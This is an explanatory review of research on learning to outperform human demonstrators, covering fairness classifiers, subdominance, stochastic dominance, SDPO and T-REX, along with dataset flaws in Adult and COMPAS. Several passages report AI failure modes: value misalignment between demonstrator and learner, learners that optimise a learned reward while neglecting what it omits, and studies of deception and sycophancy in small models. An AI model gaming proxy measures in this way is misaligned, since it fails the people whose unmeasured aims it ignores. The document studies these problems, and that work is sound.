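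Both datasets have well-known flaws. Adult comes from a 1994 survey, and nobody makes a real decision by predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and others showed in *Retiring Adult* (2021) that this cutoff was at about the 76th percentile of income overall but the 89th for women, so few women count as positives. They rebuilt the data with actual incomes and found that the size of the fairness gaps, and how well fairness methods reduced them, depended on the cutoff. The *Superhuman Fairness* experiments used only one cutoff, so the new method's advantage on Adult could change with a different one.

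The COMPAS data records new arrests, not new crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a classifier can lower its measured error by learning to predict policing. Bao, Zhou and others raised this problem in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) and argued that good results on such datasets tell us little about fairness in actual courts. The data also contains a processing mistake, which Barenstein found in 2019. ProPublica applied its two-year cutoff correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which raised the reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake has little effect on false positive and false negative rates but distorts how reliable a flag appears to be, so it affects predictive rate parity most.

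Real bail decisions would bring a more basic difficulty, the selective labels problem, because the data has outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and others named the problem in 2017 and pointed out that judges also act on information missing from the records, such as a defendant's behavior in court. Detained defendants may therefore be riskier than released defendants with identical records, and a model trained on the released group can underestimate the risk of the detained group.

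Using only the defendants with known outcomes would be especially bad for Superhuman Fairness. The judges released all of these people, so on this set every judge would look like the official in the earlier example who flagged nobody. Each demonstration would have parity and equalized odds gaps of zero, however unfairly the judge had treated the people missing from the data. A classifier that detained anyone could match those zero gaps only by detaining both groups at exactly equal rates.

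Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution called contraction. It starts with the most lenient judges, who release most defendants and so leave few outcomes unknown. The algorithm then picks more defendants to detain from those released, until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. If the court assigns cases at random, researchers can compare the reoffending rate among the defendants still released with the rate among those the stricter judge released. Contraction does not give the stricter judge's error rate or equalized odds gap, because both depend on what the people that judge detained would have done if released.

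## Does this free a learner from the limits of its human teachers?

Memarrast and colleagues present their work as fairness research, and the broader claims about AI come from other papers by Ziebart's group. In 2022, Ziebart and colleagues argued that imitation learning, and artificial intelligence more broadly, should ideally produce behaviour that beats all human demonstrations on every measure. Shah and colleagues linked this goal to AI alignment in 2025. Imitation methods usually assume that the demonstrator behaves almost optimally, but machines can have faster reactions, more precise control and better memory than people. Shah and colleagues warn that this can lead to value misalignment between the demonstrator and the learner.

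For example, a driver may leave a long gap to the car in front only because human reactions are slow. A system that assumes this driving is optimal would treat long gaps as a goal and keep them even if it could brake much sooner. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2024) presented an earlier version of the paper, *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing*, at a workshop on pluralistic alignment, or making AI serve people with different values.

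### Tests with human demonstrations

Both papers include tests on human behaviour, which the fairness experiments do not. In the 2022 test, 20 people each moved a computer cursor to a circular target 300 times. Ziebart and colleagues trained on 200 of these tasks and tested on the other 100, so the test demonstrations were new but came from the same people. They used six measures: squared distance from the target, squared speed and squared acceleration, each taken both along the straight line to the target and at right angles to it, and summed over the whole movement. Their method beat 78% of the test demonstrations on all six measures, while the maximum entropy method beat 50%.

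Slow demonstrations hurt the maximum entropy method, so Ziebart and colleagues also tried removing the slowest ones from the training data. That raised its result to 72% at best. Their own method gradually got worse, because this removed support vectors that resembled the test data. Once they had removed 70% of the training demonstrations, the maximum entropy method performed better. But when they filtered the test data in the same way, their method performed better at every level of filtering.

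This is real evidence that the method can outperform people, but the task suits a machine. A computed path can run straight to the target, so it beats people on the three sideways measures almost automatically. Along the line to the target, a path that did better on speed usually did better on acceleration too, which left one real trade-off, between closing the distance quickly and keeping the speed down. In bail decisions, much more of the variation may come from disagreement about what matters, and carrying out decisions more consistently does not resolve that disagreement.

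Shah and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They treated human play as satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a result that is good enough. A novice who lands slowly and jerkily may have wanted only to avoid a crash, and the learner should find behaviour that this novice would also accept. The learner can guarantee this by doing at least as well as the novice on every measure the novice cares about.

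The demonstrations were 100 recorded attempts at the game by non-expert players, who averaged 173 on the game's own score. The learner never sees this score. One version of the method, which practised in the simulator and compared whole flights, averaged 193. The other four versions averaged between −487 and 6, and the five baselines averaged between −569 and −75.

The winning version beat the average player, but the best human attempt scored 303. That version was also the best of five, and picking it out required the game's score, which a real task might not have. Beating the baselines proves little because they did so badly. Behavioural cloning scored about 250 points below the players it copied, perhaps because small steering errors took the craft into positions no player had recorded.

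### Learning without inferring what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that inverse reinforcement learning cannot work out people's goals from their behaviour without assumptions about how they make mistakes. Their argument treats behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of pursuing it, and many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Suppose an official's decisions have a parity gap of 0.10. There are at least three explanations:

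- The official wants no gap but makes mistakes.
- The official does not mind a gap of 0.10 and decides exactly as intended.
- The official wants a much larger gap and keeps failing to produce it.

All three can predict the same decisions in every case, so more data from this official cannot distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. The second description reverses the person's values but is only slightly longer than the first.

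Ziebart and colleagues cite this result as a reason to avoid modelling human error at all. Subdominance does not require a choice between the first two explanations, because a classifier with a lower error rate and a smaller parity gap than the official serves both an official who wanted no gap and one who didn't mind it. It does not serve an official who wanted a larger gap, but the method excludes that possibility by assuming that smaller gaps are better. The theorem still holds, but the people who choose the measures supply the missing assumption.

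*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) similarly finds that demonstrations alone cannot reveal the reward function, but that a system can still learn to behave well if the true reward belongs to a small known class. In some cases, a system can earn the maximum reward without any examples, even though no number of examples would be enough to copy a particular demonstrator.

### What people still have to supply

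Someone must choose the measures, decide whether higher or lower is better for each, and provide a way to compute them. The cursor and game experiments also needed a simulator or a model of how actions change the situation. The fairness experiments needed true outcomes, which bail officials don't know when they decide. Much of the classifier's potential advantage therefore comes from information that the demonstrations do not contain.

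The measures limit what the learner can improve. It can become better than its teachers at reducing errors and gaps, but it can't discover that they overlooked something important. The method has nothing to train on where nobody can compute a measure of success, as with the soundness of a new moral argument.

A longer list of measures would cover more people's concerns, and *Superhuman Fairness* recommends choosing measures broad enough to express every stakeholder's preferences. But each added measure is another on which the classifier can do worse than a demonstration. If a classifier beats 95% of demonstrations on each measure and the wins are independent, it beats about 81% of them on every measure when there are four, but only about 36% when there are twenty. The drop would be smaller if the measures were related, because a classifier would tend to win or lose on them together. Memarrast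 and colleagues leave much larger numbers of measures to future work.

"Superhuman Fairness" concedes that direct training is better when the trade-off is known, and it lists two other limitations. The classifier is "oblivious" to any idea of fairness outside the chosen measures, and outperforming the human decisions may not make it fair enough if those decisions were not well-intentioned. For example, if every official has a parity gap of at least 0.30, a classifier with a gap of 0.25 beats them all on parity but is still very unfair.

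In Lunar Lander, one of the five versions did well on the original, hand-written measures but scored badly in the game. This version learned its own three measures by comparing acceptable with unacceptable demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then tested how often it beat demonstrations on all the original measures, compared with how often one random demonstration beat another. With synthetic demonstrations, it beat them 2.24 times as often as they beat each other, the best result of any method. But its average game score was −269, while the demonstrations averaged 113 and the other four versions averaged between 266 and 268.

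The hand-written measures track quantities such as position, speed and angle, but do not directly record whether the craft landed safely. They also add up over the flight, so a quick crash might produce lower totals than a long, careful landing. Shah and colleagues do not give this explanation. They cite the version's high acceptability in most of their environments as some evidence that a learner doesn't need to know which measures the demonstrator cares about, but the game score is evidence against relying on that claim.

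The mismatch also occurred without learned measures. On a simulated hopping robot, a baseline called GAIL, which trains a learner to be indistinguishable from its demonstrators, had an acceptability ratio of 6.40, but its true score was 601, below the demonstrations' average of 858. Learned measures worked well on a simulated walking robot, where they produced the highest true score of any method, 2,592, compared with 891 for the demonstrations. But the acceptability ratio was a poor predictor of which cases would go wrong.

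### When the teachers want different things

Even with the right measures, a learner that always makes the same compromise may lose what some people valued in the demonstrations. For example, half the demonstrated drives might be fast and half smooth. A passenger who cares about speed rates the fast ones 10 and the smooth ones 2, and a passenger who cares about comfort does the reverse. Both rate a middling drive 7. The demonstrations average 6 for each passenger, so a system that always produces the middling drive beats the average for both, but neither passenger gets the drives they rated 10.

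Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, compare whole distributions of rewards instead of averages. One distribution stochastically dominates another if it reaches every threshold at least as often. They require this dominance across a range of reward functions, so the learner has to support distinct kinds of demonstration. In the example, the middling drive fails because half the demonstrations reach 10 and it never does.

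An equivalent test is whether each of the learner's drives can be paired with a different demonstration so that the learner's drive is at least as good in every pair. Farajzadeh and colleagues find pairs for training using optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two distributions with the smallest total penalty.

Stochastic dominance is always achievable in principle, because a perfect copy of the demonstrations' distribution satisfies it with ties. That copy would usually have a low γ, since one person's demonstration rarely beats another's on everything. But the middling drive fails stochastic dominance, even though it is better on average for both passengers. If each passenger gets one random drive, many people would take a certain 7 over an even chance of 10 or 2. Keeping both styles makes more sense when passengers can choose between them.

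*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (SDPO; Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, May 2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's rankings of its outputs. Standard versions treat differences between rankings as noise around one shared preference, so a majority can override everyone else. SDPO starts from an existing system and shifts probability from one output to another only if every user ranks the second higher.

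Suppose one user ranks four outputs A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. The method can shift probability from C and D to A or B, but not between A and B, because the users disagree about which is better. The shift improves the expected result for both users under any reward function that fits their rankings, so nobody has to estimate those functions.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on a simulated robot that travels from a start to a goal. Two simulated rankers both favoured short routes, but only one favoured routes that avoided certain regions. The starting system was trained by behavioural cloning on demonstrations that reflected both preferences. The table gives the change in average reward, in standard deviations of the starting system's reward.

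| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Equal mixture of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward model | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 |
| Self-play preference optimization | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 |
| SDPO | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 |

Only SDPO improved results for both rankers. Self-play, which trains the system through comparisons between its own outputs, did better on the equal mixture, so protecting the second ranker meant a worse result on that mixture. In a direct test of stochastic dominance, Farajzadeh and colleagues tried to pair 100 new routes with 100 old ones so that the ranker preferred the new route in each pair. This worked for 100% of SDPO's routes with the first ranker and 98.8% with the second, compared with 100% and 41% for self-play.

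Two simulated rankers are an easy case, because each additional user can only reduce the number of changes that everyone accepts, and one user can block a change that all the others want. The method also measures improvement relative to the starting system, so if that system already favours some users, those users can keep their advantage.

Other groups are working on similar problems. Wu, Zhao and Wu, in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use stochastic dominance to learn a distribution of possible rewards from an expert's behaviour. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, find that pooling all the demonstrations from experts with conflicting aims can produce behaviour that is worse on every objective than an available alternative. Their algorithm separates the experts' data where it conflicts and pools the rest. It assumes that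 each expert achieves an optimal trade-off, so it is designed to match the experts' performance rather than exceed it.

### Other ways to surpass a teacher

T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses demonstrations that someone has ranked by quality. It learns a reward function that agrees with the ranking, then optimises that reward, which can take it past the best demonstration if the pattern continues to hold. Rankings can reflect qualities that nobody knows how to measure, but people have to do the ranking, and Ziebart and colleagues wanted to avoid that work.

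No method was best overall in the comparison by Shah and colleagues. On the hopping robot, a version of T-REX that used the hand-written measures scored 2,657, compared with 1,470 for the best subdominance result. On a pole-balancing task, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators did. Shah and colleagues see this as a general risk of optimising hard for one learned reward, because the system can neglect whatever the reward leaves out.

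They also removed up to 40% of the demonstrations, starting with the best. On pole balancing, both methods still outperformed the best demonstrations. Subdominance was more robust to the loss on most of the other tasks, but T-REX did exceptionally well on a simulated running robot. In *Beyond-expert Performance With Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu, Bossens and colleagues (2025) instead have the learner explore beyond the situations the expert demonstrated.

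Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on knowledge the learner already has. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level. When they adjusted the training to reinforce GPT-4's own confident answers, it often came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, far above its teacher. They think a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and weak labels only need to draw it out. The logistic regression in the fairness experiments had no such knowledge, so its improvement had to come from the measures and the true outcomes.

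A learner's dependence on measurable goals also matters when AI systems do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. AI systems have no similar measure to optimise when judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.
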